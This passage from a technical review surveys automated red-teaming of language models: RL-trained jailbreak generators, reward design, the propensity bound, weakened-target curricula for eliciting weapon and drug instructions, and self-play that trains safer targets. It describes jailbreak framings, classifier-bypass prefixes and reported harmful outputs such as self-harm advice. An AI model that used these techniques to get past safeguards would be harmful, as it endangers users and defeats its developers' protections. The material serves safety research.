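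The malware figures are also hard to interpret, because the detector checks only whether a reply contains code. It is practically impossible for a program to decide whether code is malicious. The detector missed PowerShell code and some Python code, so some real failures went uncounted. It could also count as a failure a reply in which the target declined the harmful part and wrote harmless code instead.

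In earlier experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues trained separate generators for control sequences, data leaks and malware, rewarding each one directly with the detector for its type of failure. Failure rates usually rose, but generators sometimes copied the example in their prompt, and the malware generator learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which was enough to get some code. Padmakumar and colleagues found little of this in the generator trained on many goals, whose test cases were longer and more specific. They credit the detailed prompts and the variety of rubrics.

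### The choice of target, judge and training time

The target used in training mattered, though not consistently. On the training goals, generators trained against other models did less well against Gemma than against Qwen3-8B, so a tester interested in Gemma would do better to train against Gemma. On the unseen goals, however, the generator trained against Qwen3-8B had the higher average, so the checkpoint that looked best on the training goals was not the best on the unseen ones. Every result comes from a single run, and a difference of eight points between two runs could easily be due to chance.

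Using the target as its own judge generally worked better than using Qwen3-8B, although one might expect a model to judge its own failures poorly. This may simply be because larger models are better judges. Qwen3-8B was one of the three targets, and in that case the two options were identical. The other two targets are both larger than Qwen3-8B.

Three passes through the training prompts gave the best results on the training goals. On some unseen goals, the failure rate peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the generator begins to overfit to its training goals after the first pass.

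### A diversity reward that sometimes ruined training

Training made successful test cases slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. To counter this, Padmakumar and colleagues collected test cases from the untrained Qwen3-8B and added a reward for new test cases that differ from them. This reward works like the curiosity method's embedding reward, but it compares each new test case with this fixed collection instead of the generator's own history.

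The new term worked well in a one-pass run against Qwen3-8B. The failure rate fell a little on the training goals but rose on the unseen ones, and successful test cases became more varied than even the untrained model's. But when Padmakumar and colleagues added it to their best set-up, which used Gemma as target and judge and three passes, training collapsed and the generator hardly ever succeeded, even on the training goals.

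They call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that more tuning might fix it. The reward's design suggests some likely causes, though nobody has tested them. The collection never changes, so the term doesn't respond to what the generator is writing now. The collected test cases were also sensible attempts at the assigned goals, so the generator can differ from them by no longer making sensible attempts.

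GRPO may have made this worse, because the diversity term gives it something to learn from even when all five attempts in a group fail. Suppose the five have average similarities of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.34 to the collection. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these trivial differences into advantages from $1.41$ to $-1.41$. For comparison, a lone success in a group of five gets an advantage of $2$ without the term. Whenever the generator was failing, training would therefore have pushed it strongly and consistently away from its earlier outputs, whether or not that helped. If this lowered the target's failure rate, more groups would have contained only failed attempts, and the generator would have been pushed this way more often.

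The size of the success reward also matters here. The main text gives it as 1, but the appendix on diversity gives 0.2 for both of these runs, with equal weight on the two terms. If 0.2 is correct, an unsuccessful test case can earn a higher reward than a successful one. For example, a successful test case with a similarity of 0.4 earns $0.2-0.4=-0.2$, while an unsuccessful one with a similarity of 0.1 earns $-0.1$.

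The weights can't be the whole explanation, because the run that worked used the same ones. The two runs differed in target, judge and length, and Padmakumar et al. lacked the computing power to try the combinations. One remedy is to reward a test case for being different only when it succeeds. He et al. do this explicitly, and multiplying the rewards, as in the OpenAI method, has much the same effect.

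## Finding rare failures with realistic inputs

The generators described so far had some successes to learn from at the start. Even the untrained prompts in OpenAI's experiments worked 1% or 2% of the time. But if the target fails only once in a million samples, like the failures that Jones and colleagues expect to emerge only after release, a training run of 400 steps with 64 test cases each has about a 2.5% chance of finding even one failure in its 25,600 queries. Almost every reward is then zero, and GRPO provides no learning signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

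A generator that may write anything will usually find failures, but often worthless ones. It can ask the target to repeat an offensive sentence, or string together tokens that no user would type. Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation have the same problem. Another driver can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from the resulting crash. They solved this by rewarding the search for finding *likely* failures.

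### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others introduced *adaptive stress testing* in 2015. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues described the full method and applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

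The adversary controls random disturbances in the simulation, here mostly the manoeuvres that pilots make when they have no instruction to follow. A statistical model built from radar data gives each disturbance $x_t$ a probability density $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ in the current situation $s_t$. The total reward for a simulated encounter is

$$G=\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E&\text{if it ends in a failure}\\-d&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

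where $R_E$ is a constant and $d$ is the *miss distance*, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. The miss distance gives the search something to improve before it has found any failure, since a miss by 300 feet earns more than a miss by 3,000.

The logarithms add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. All failing runs get the same $R_E$, so the most likely failure scores highest. Suppose that $R_E$ is zero and that distances are in feet. A failure with a log-likelihood of $-40$ scores $-40$, a more plausible failure might score $-20$, and an ordinary flight with a log-likelihood of $-5$ that misses by 300 feet scores $-305$. The search therefore favors any failure over a miss, and likelier failures over less likely ones. This ordering holds only if the score lost by missing is larger than any realistic difference in log-likelihood, so $R_E$ must be large when failures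 require very improbable sequences.

The early work used Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained neural network. This method builds a tree of choices and spends more time on the promising branches. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it because ACAS X came as compiled software with a hidden internal state. The choices in the tree were seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more probable failures with less computation.

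In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the tree search found 18 near collisions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The starting positions already made a near collision likely, and the search then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find, so the 18% is not an accident rate. With three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions in 100 encounters, including one in which all three aircraft received conflicting instructions and none gained height. The developers already knew of that fault and were working on it.

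Some of the other failures were still far-fetched. In several, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Real pilots would do this even less often than the model predicted, because the simulation left out the effect of the traffic warning they would get first. A search for the most likely failures can therefore return unrealistic ones if its probability model is unrealistic.

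The same researchers also ran ACAS X and the older system side by side and rewarded failures in one that the other avoided. Searching from 2,700 starting situations in each direction, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system failed. A developer could use such a reward to look for faults that an update to a language model has introduced.

### Learning to work backwards from an output

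For text, a language model can take the place of the radar data, since it assigns a probability to any prompt. Li and colleagues, who worked partly at the non-profit laboratory Transluce, build this into the objective of their *investigator*, a generator that reads a desired output $y$ and writes a prompt $x$ to elicit it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_t(y\mid x)\right]+\beta_1H(p_\theta)+\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_t(x)\right]$$

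The first term rewards prompts that make the output probable, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluency as measured by the target. If both weights are 1, the best generator writes each prompt $x$ with probability proportional to $p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the text before $y$ was $x$, if the target had written both. The objective trains the generator to match this whole distribution, whereas adaptive stress testing would look for only the single most likely prompt.

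In their first experiment, however, Li and colleagues used $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.1$. The optimum is then proportional to $p_t(x)^{1/6}\,p_t(y\mid x)^{1/0.6}$, so a prompt that is a million times less probable as text has only ten times less weight, all else equal. Most of the fluency probably came from starting with a pretrained model, which they also credit.

Training has three stages, and none of them has to wait for a rare output to appear by chance.

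The first is supervised learning on reversed pairs, where the generator learns to predict the prompt from the target's output. The pairs are easy to collect by running the target on prompts, and they don't need to include failures. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B continue a million 64-token passages of web text, then trained another copy of the model to write each passage given its continuation. The resulting generator writes prompts on the right subject, but they don't reliably produce the exact output.

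The second stage is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs in which one is better. Here the generator writes several prompts for the same $y$, and in each pair the winner $x^w$ is the prompt that gives $y$ the higher probability. Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(h(x^w)-h(x^l)\bigr),\qquad h(x)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid y)}$$

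where $x^l$ is the loser and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The formula follows from the optimum under a KL penalty, where the reward equals $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. The constant cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, so DPO can fit the generator to the preferences directly, without a separate reward model. If one prompt gives the output a probability of $10^{-12}$ and another $10^{-9}$, sampling would almost certainly never produce it from either, but the second still wins and the generator still learns.

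DPO also narrowed the generator. Some runs mostly learned to ask the target to repeat the string, which is effective and uninteresting. The third stage therefore runs DPO again, starting from the supervised model each time, with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds would write:

$$r_i(x,y)=\log p_t(y\mid x)-\lambda\log \bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y),\qquad\lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2$$

Here $\bar p_{i-1}$ is a mixture of the generators from all previous rounds. If that mixture gives one prompt probability $e^{-20}$ and another $e^{-60}$, then at $\lambda=0.5$ the second has an advantage of 20. After the generator in one round learned repetition, the next round's generator found prompts that lead into the string with a heading or summary. Li and colleagues show that the procedure is a form of the *Frank–Wolfe algorithm*, which optimises a complicated objective by repeatedly solving a simpler approximation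 and averaging the solutions.

They applied it to jailbreaking Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 harmful requests from a standard collection and 25 candidate prompts per request.

| Generator | Success rate (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42 | 0.33 |
| DPO (first round) | 98 | 0.30 |
| Second round | 88 | 0.29 |
| Third round | 80 | 0.39 |
| Fourth round | 86 | 0.55 |
| All four combined | 98 | 2.08 |

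Each round was still fairly narrow on its own, and the variety came mainly from combining four generators that had settled on different strategies. This seems more dependable than relying on one generator to maintain several strategies, though it requires training several generators.

The prompts succeeded on 100% of these requests and on 98.8% of 574 harmful strings that the target had to reproduce exactly. The first figure depends on a GPT-4 judge that Li and colleagues acknowledge gives some false positives. Prompts trained against the 8B model also worked on 98% of the requests with Llama 3.3 70B, 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 16% or 28% with GPT-4o, depending on where in the input they appeared. The real conversations used in the supervised stage may contain jailbreaks written by people. When synthetic conversations replaced them, the success rates fell to 88% for Llama 3.3 70B, 0%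 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and at most 8% for GPT-4o. Much of the transfer to commercial models may therefore have come from human-written jailbreaks in the training data.

The experiments that describe the output with a question for a judge are closer to ordinary use. One set of 3,600 goals targeted common misconceptions, and another of 3,804 targeted signs of psychological disorders taken from a diagnostic manual. The generator first wrote an answer that would satisfy the judge and then a prompt for that answer, which worked much better than writing the prompt directly. With 25 candidates per goal, the combined generators succeeded on 85% of the first set and 81% of the second. The supervised model alone succeeded on 82% and 76%, so the later stages added little. These rates are also much higher than the success rate of a single attempt may be. If candidates succeeded independently and equally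 often, a rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85% over 25 attempts.

### The propensity bound

The log-probability of an exact string is a graded reward, but most failures have no single exact wording. A target can encourage self-harm in too many ways for a tester to add up all their probabilities. In June 2025 Transluce proposed the *propensity bound*, or PRBO, a lower bound on the probability that a model shows a described behaviour (Chowdhury, 2025).

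The idea is to sample answers from a second distribution $q(y\mid x)$, the *proposal*, which shows the behaviour readily, and then to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target. Let $s(x,y)$ be the judge's score between 0 and 1. The probability that the target fails on test case $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_y p_t(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)$$

Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns this into an average over the proposal's answers:

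$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p_t(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,s(x,y)\right]$$

(If the proposal never gives some of the target's failing answers, the right-hand side is smaller than $f(x)$, which does no harm to a lower bound.) Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log f(x)\ge\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\bigl[\log s(x,y)+\log p_t(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

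The expression in brackets is the reward for one sampled answer. Applying Jensen's inequality again, now to the average over test cases, shows that the generator's average reward is a lower bound on the log of its expected failure rate.

Suppose the proposal gives a harmful answer to each of two test cases, and each answer has a score of 1 and a log-probability of $-60$ under the proposal. Under the target, the log-probability is $-80$ for the first answer and $-74$ for the second, so the rewards are $-20$ and $-14$. If the proposal's other answers were similar, the target's failure probabilities would be at least $2\times10^{-9}$ and $8\times10^{-7}$. Ten thousand samples from the target would probably show no failure on either test case, but the reward is clearly higher for the second because, like the miss distance, it measures how close the target came to failing.

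The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the KL divergence from the proposal $q$ to the target's own distribution of failing answers. The bound is exact if $q$ matches that distribution and can be very loose otherwise. Small mismatches compound over long answers. If $q$ gives each token of a 300-token answer a probability only 10% higher than the target does, the ratio $p_t/q$ falls to about $4\times10^{-13}$. A high bound is good evidence of a problem, but a low one could mean either that the target is safe or that $q$ is a poor match.

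Once the generator has improved, the target's own answers become informative too. A later version of the reward, described by Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, samples one answer from each model:

$$\max\bigl\{\log s(x,y_q)+\log p_t(y_q\mid x)-\log q(y_q\mid x),\;\log s(x,y_t)\bigr\}-\log 2$$

Taking the maximum of the two terms would normally invalidate a lower bound, but subtracting $\log 2$ keeps this one valid. This works because the exponentials of both terms are unbiased estimates of $f(x)$, and their average is at least half the larger one.

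### Failures that ordinary users might meet

The bound does not reward realistic test cases. Both $p_t(y\mid x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$ take $x$ as given, so a bizarre prompt scores as high as a plausible one if the answers are the same. The reward needs a separate term for realism, such as the fluency term above or a KL penalty. A judge that reads the test case can also supply this term. The implementation by Burzyński and colleagues includes such a judge and gives the lowest possible score to the answer for any test case the judge rejects. A tester could ask this judge whether an ordinary user could plausibly write the message.

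Transluce aimed to find harmful answers to realistic prompts in natural language. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* lists Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models as targets. In the best-known example, Qwen 2.5 14B recommended cutting off a finger to cure writer's block. According to a Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce used a proposal model to find such cases because rewards are sparse.

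By July 2026, Transluce had assembled a much larger collection. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each set off by a single message. One model told a seriously ill user that the only loving act was to end their life and spare the family's savings. Another made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning grout, and a third answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers to the same prompt, and others in almost all of them. So a failure that is extremely rare across all users can be quite predictable for a particular message.

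These prompts read like things people might write, but the wording of some makes the failure more likely. One that led to detailed instructions for self-harm asked for a friendship ritual that was "visceral and physical". The request is innocent and the answer is still a serious fault, but a search for realistic prompts will favour wording that pushes the target towards failure as far as the realism check allows.

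The judge also needs to be more accurate when the behaviour is rare. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin, and the search turned up transcripts that contained it. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts from the search, revised the judge's questions wherever it disagreed with the labels, and repeated this until the judge and the labels consistently matched. They found the prompts by using access to the target's internals to evolve them towards a behaviour, and by generating and testing very large numbers of them. The catalogue is therefore stronger evidence that realistic failures exist than it is for training a generator.

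Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, approach realism differently by searching for categories of user query that make a model violate its specification. A category that reliably causes violations can cover many messages that real users will send, whereas a single strange prompt may never occur in practice.

### Starting with an easier problem

A tester can give the generator an easier problem first instead of a denser reward. One option is to fine-tune the generator before reinforcement learning, which is called a *warm start*. Another is to begin with goals the generator sometimes achieves, as Nellessen and Kachman did with Slingshot. Burzyński and colleagues propose a third option, making the *target* easier.

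They fine-tune a copy of the target to stop refusing harmful requests, and record the change in its weights, $\Delta W$. The generator then trains against a sequence of targets with weights

$$W_0+\alpha\,\Delta W,\qquad\alpha=1,\;0.8,\;0.6,\;0.4,\;0.2,\;0$$

where $W_0$ are the original weights. Training moves to the next target once the average score in a group of test cases reaches 60 out of 100, and it finishes on the unmodified model. (A less safe variant of a model can also help to estimate how often a failure occurs, as in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.)

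Burzyński and colleagues trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen models to elicit instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives or illegal drugs. They compared this curriculum with the propensity bound, which used the fully weakened target as the proposal, and with direct training after a warm start. They first chose four behaviours per target that a warm-started generator had never elicited in about 5,100 attempts, and trained a separate generator for each. Then they trained single generators on eight behaviours and tested them on 39 others. The table gives average success rates per attempt against the original targets, under a strict judge.

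| Training | Target | Warm start, direct training (%) | Propensity bound (%) | Weakened targets first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| One behaviour | Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| One behaviour | gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 45 |
| Eight behaviours | Gemma 4 31B | 7 | 60 | 44 |
| Eight behaviours | gpt-oss-120b | 56 | 63 | 54 |

The warm start cut the generator's own refusal rate from 92% to under 2% on harmful prompts held out from the fine-tuning. But direct training on one very hard behaviour usually produced no successes to reinforce. With eight behaviours, direct training against gpt-oss-120b did about as well as the curriculum, probably because some of the eight were easier and what the generator learned from them helped with the rest. If so, a varied set of goals may provide an easy start without a planned curriculum, as long as the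 target fails at some of them. Against Gemma, however, two of the three direct runs made almost no progress.

The propensity bound's results are harder to explain, because it was best on both targets with eight behaviours but nearly useless with one. In many of the single-behaviour runs, the generator kept refusing to write test cases. A warm start removed the refusals in a follow-up on one explosive, but only one run in three succeeded, and quadrupling the number of test cases per step didn't help.

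The propensity bound may have done worse partly because of tuning. Burzyński and colleagues tried 17 settings of the bound on one nerve agent, with one run each. Only one setting had a success rate above 1%. It reached 20%, and they used it for everything else. They also counted every token of the answer in the correction, whereas earlier code apparently stopped at 64. Counting them all is right for a lower bound but makes the correction large and noisy for long technical answers. The strict judge also hides some progress. For one drug, 96% of the answers from the Gemma model without reasoning met at least one of the judge's six content criteria, but none met all six. The comparison is good evidence that the curriculum is easier to get working on a single hard behaviour, but weaker evidence that the bound can't work there.

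In tests of the curriculum on the same nerve agent, going from full strength to zero in two steps instead of five left all three runs stuck at the unmodified target. Moving to the next step at an average score of 20 made one run in three fail earlier. Without a KL penalty, success rates held up, but two of three generators produced test cases with almost no variety. The successful test cases mostly gave the target an expert role and presented the request as teaching or research. They became less openly adversarial as the target got harder to jailbreak, so a stronger target can itself push a generator towards more natural text. These test cases are still jailbreaks, though, and not messages from an unsuspecting user.

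In practice, the choice of method may depend on access to the target. The curriculum needs the target's weights, and the propensity bound needs the target's probabilities for answers that another model wrote, so neither works through an interface that returns only text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses this harder case for prompt injection. It identifies the same cold start in PISmith, whose injections can all fail against robust frontier models, and trains with a curriculum that needs neither weights nor probabilities. A curriculum can also vary the difficulty of the request itself. Burzyński and colleagues describe a 2026 method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for a prefix that gets a harmful request past a safety classifier. The search starts with a corrupted version of the request and gradually restores the original text as the prefix improves.

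## Training the target in the same rounds

A generator trained against a fixed target has no incentive to find a second weakness once it has found one that works. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a generator this way and used GPT-4o to sort its test cases into 35 known tactics, and 86.3% of them fell under a single tactic. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, give a similar example, in which 54.7% of the test cases were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing someone.

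Novelty rewards and assigned goals are meant to fix this by changing what the generator is rewarded for. Another option is to repair the weakness in the target, so that exploiting it no longer earns much reward. In the toy example with questions C and D, which initially work equally well, if the developer trains the target until it fails on C only 1% of the time, C earns 0.01 while D still earns 0.6.

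The generator still has to generate D. If training on C has reduced the probability of D to one in a million, D will appear in about one of every 1,000 batches of 1,000 test cases. A fresh copy of the original generator, which might write D 10% of the time, would produce it about 100 times in the first batch. Some schemes therefore restart the generator after each repair.

### The game and its payoffs

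With both models in training, each has its own objective. The generator $p$ chooses test cases to raise its reward, and the target $p_t$ chooses answers to raise a different one:

$$\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{gen}}(x,y)\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{p_t}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{tgt}}(x,y)\right]$$

Both averages depend on both models, so this is a game. It is *zero-sum* if $R_{\text{gen}}=-R_{\text{tgt}}$, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

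Liu and colleagues use a zero-sum game in their scheme, Self-RedTeam. The generator rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a classifier labels the rewritten request as harmful or not, the answer as harmful or not, and the answer as a refusal or not. The target gains or loses one amount depending on whether its answer is harmless, and another depending on whether it refused when it should have. If both amounts are 1, the payoffs are:

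| Request, as labelled | Target's answer | Target's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful and harmless | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 |

(The generator also earns a reward for keeping the original request's intent, and both models earn one for using the right format. These terms are not zero-sum.)

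The last row is a weakness in these payoffs. The generator earns no more for eliciting a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request than for a needless refusal, so it has little incentive to find the failures that ordinary users are most likely to meet.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against zero-sum payoffs. Their target should help with harmless requests and *deflect* harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the generator's reward were the negative of the target's, the generator could earn reward by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. They therefore reward the target for complying with harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones, and reward the generator for getting the target to deflect a harmless request or comply with a harmful one.

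| Answer to a harmful request | Target | Generator, zero-sum | Generator, swapped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum column, the generator gets the same reward for gibberish as for a real failure, and gibberish is probably easier to elicit. With the swap, the generator is rewarded only for compliance. This objection holds for a judge that grades the quality of a deflection, but it is weaker against Self-RedTeam. Gibberish contains no harmful content and isn't a refusal, so that generator gets 0 or −2 for it under the first table. Paulus and colleagues don't describe an ablation with a zero-sum version of their scheme, so it is unclear how much the swap contributes to their results.

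### Rounds of supervised repair

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, alternate supervised rounds for the two models. Both began as LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on about 3,900 ordinary instructions and answers. The generator also trained on 1,700 handwritten adversarial prompts, from which it learned to read one prompt and write another of the same type. Each of the four rounds has the same steps:

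1. The generator reads test cases that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score every answer for safety and for helpfulness.
3. Test cases that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the generator, each paired with the older test case that inspired it.
4. Answers that score well on both scales become training examples for the target.

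The target thus learns from its own good answers, and a test case that makes it fail mostly trains the generator. When good answers are scarce, the target has little to learn from. In the first round, Ge and colleagues added answers that the target wrote with a safety instruction in its prompt. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each test case so they could pick a good one.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
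|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on held-out handwritten prompts (%) | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Failure rate on the generator's test cases (%) | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The safety model that selected the training data also produced these rates. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the handwritten prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Compared with the annotators, the safety model overcounted failures before training and undercounted them afterwards. The target may have learned to produce responses that this particular model rates as safe. Alternatively, the safety model may miss the subtler failures of safer models, since it also found only about half as many failures as people did in ChatGPT and GPT-4. Helpfulness scores fell by 3% to 4% between the first round and the last on one test set and hardly changed on another.

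Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only a tenth of test cases were succeeding, too few to provide enough training data. Any generator that learns only from successful test cases faces this limit against an improving target, because it has fewer examples to learn from as the remaining failures become harder to find.

Yun and colleagues repair the target and then restart the generator. Their generator is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained as a flow network, and their targets have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At regular intervals, they have the target generate refusals to all the successful test cases so far and train it on those refusals. They then reset the generator to its original weights and empty its replay buffer, so that it doesn't learn from old successes to look for weaknesses the target no longer has. Variety leveled off within five rounds,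 and the repairs added only 6% to the training time.

They measure variety by the category of harm that Llama Guard assigns to each test case, because embedding distance had given high scores to generators whose test cases kept falling into the same few categories. By this measure, restarting against a repaired target clearly increased variety. A final generator, refitted on the successes from every round, then supplied 1,024 test cases for training the original target. This training reduced the failure rate from 60.4% to 0.3%, averaged over four targets and the attacks from all the methods compared. Training on test cases from an ordinary flow network reduced it only to 9.0%.

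In a head-to-head test, the new generator succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target repaired with the ordinary flow network's test cases. The ordinary flow network succeeded 0.07% of the time against the new target. Yun and colleagues describe this as a more than 400-fold gain. That ratio isn't very informative, because it compares different generators attacking different targets, and the smaller rate is so close to zero that a handful of extra successes would change the ratio greatly. The 31% is informative by itself, since it shows how many failures the ordinary flow network had left unrepaired.

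### Cycling, forgetting and populations of opponents

Training each side against the other's latest version can lead to a cycle. Suppose the generator has two tactics and the target can guard against only one at a time. The generator uses the first tactic until the target learns to resist it, then switches to the second. As the target learns to resist the second, it forgets how to resist the first, so the generator switches back. Each update works against the current opponent, but the target is always vulnerable to one of the tactics.

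Game theorists call such games, including rock-paper-scissors, *non-transitive*. The usual remedy is to train against a mixture of past opponents. If the target faces both tactics equally often, it can't do well by specialising in one.

Ma and colleagues apply this idea to language models with 3 billion parameters. They keep a population of generators and a population of targets. In each round, they train a new generator with PPO against targets drawn from the existing population, then train a new target against the generators in the same way. A solver sets how often to draw each model by finding an approximate equilibrium of the table of results between the two populations. Each conversation has three turns, and the generator takes over after an opening prompt from a human-written dataset. The generator's reward is the judge's toxicity score plus a term for variety, and the target gets the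 negative of that reward.

They measure progress by *exploitability*, the total that the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response:

$$\mathrm{Expl}=\sum_{i}\left(\max_{\sigma_i'}U_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\right)$$

Here $U_i$ is side $i$'s average reward, $\sigma_i$ is its current mixture of models, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is its opponent's mixture. Exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. Nobody can find the best response among all possible language models, so measured exploitability is based on the strongest response found, and the true value may be higher.

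Matches between models from different rounds give more convincing evidence. If a generator's success rate falls during joint training, the current pair's results can't show whether the target improved or the generator got worse. Ma and colleagues' cross-round matches show that both sides improved. The last generators succeeded about 70% of the time against the untrained target, compared with 40% for the untrained generator, and the untrained generator almost never succeeded against the last targets.

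Testing a target against a single generator can also be misleading. In these matches, a target trained against one fixed generator had an average toxicity score of −9.65 against that generator (negative scores are safe), but +7.43 against the generators from the population.

Ma and colleagues argue that red teaming is strongly non-transitive, citing the variance of the payoffs, which first rose and then fell during training. Cycling could produce this pattern, but so could both sides improving at different speeds. A direct test would be to look for three or more models that beat one another in a circle. Language models may also be less prone to cycling than the two-tactic example suggests, since a large model can usually learn to resist both tactics. In *MART*, which has no population, the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts fell in every round.

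The other schemes guard against forgetting with less work. Yun and colleagues keep the successes from all rounds and train the final target on the mixture, starting from its original weights. Liu and colleagues leave half of the requests unmodified, so the target still trains on plain ones. Paulus and colleagues generate the training test cases and answers using a moving average of each model's recent weights, so that neither model changes too sharply in response to the other's last update.

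### Updating both sides online

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both roles, rewriting requests under one instruction and answering them under another. It reasons before each move, but its opponent receives only the result. Training runs for 200 steps, each using fresh examples from both roles. Because the two roles have opposite rewards, Liu and colleagues normalise the advantages for each role separately, which they found critical. Sharing one model saves memory, but Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a target.

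Paulus and colleagues therefore train two separate models in AdvGame. For each request, the generator writes two versions, and the target answers each version twice. A judge, which only makes comparisons, picks the better of the target's two answers to each version, then compares the two chosen answers to decide which version was the better attack. Both models learn from these preferences with DPO for up to 1,000 steps. A version that changes the meaning of the original request can never win.

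Bullwinkel and colleagues train both models with GRPO, switching between them every 10 steps for up to 500 steps. The generator first trains alone against GPT-4.1. If both models start untrained, the target soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, and then almost every reward is the same. The target's reward on a harmful request is one minus the generator's main reward. Half of the requests in each of the target's batches are harmless, and a judge scores the answers to those for relevance and detail.

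| Scheme | Order of updates | Training signal | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Both models once per round | Supervised learning on selected test cases and answers | 4 rounds |
| Ma and colleagues | A new generator, then a new target | PPO with zero-sum rewards | 15 rounds |
| Yun and colleagues | Generator, target repair, generator restart | Flow network for the generator, refusals for the target | 5 rounds |
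| Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles at every step | Policy gradient, zero-sum apart from format and intent | 200 steps |
| Paulus and colleagues | Two models at every step | Preferences, with swapped criteria | Up to 1,000 steps |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Two models, switching every 10 steps | GRPO, opposed on harmful requests | Up to 500 steps |

The next table gives the main results. The last three rows all concern Qwen2.5 7B and the jailbreak prompts in HarmBench.

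| Scheme | Target's failure rate (%) | Ordinary helpfulness | Variety of test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 31.4 → 4.8 (people: 17.2 → 8.0) | Scores down 3% to 4% at most | No figure |
| Ma and colleagues | 52 → 1 on human-written openings, about 10 in later turns | Some loss, smaller with longer dialogues | Higher than with a fixed opponent |
| Yun and colleagues | 60.4 → 0.3 | Six benchmarks between −0.6 and +3.2 points | More categories of harm each round, up to five |
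| Liu and colleagues | 27.8 → 16.1 | Win rate in a chat benchmark 33.4% → 34.9% | 17.8% higher than with a fixed target |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 → 4.7 | Between −2.3 and +5.8 points on four benchmarks | No figure |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 → 4.7 | Knowledge test 73.5% → 73.3% | Narrowed to a few framings |

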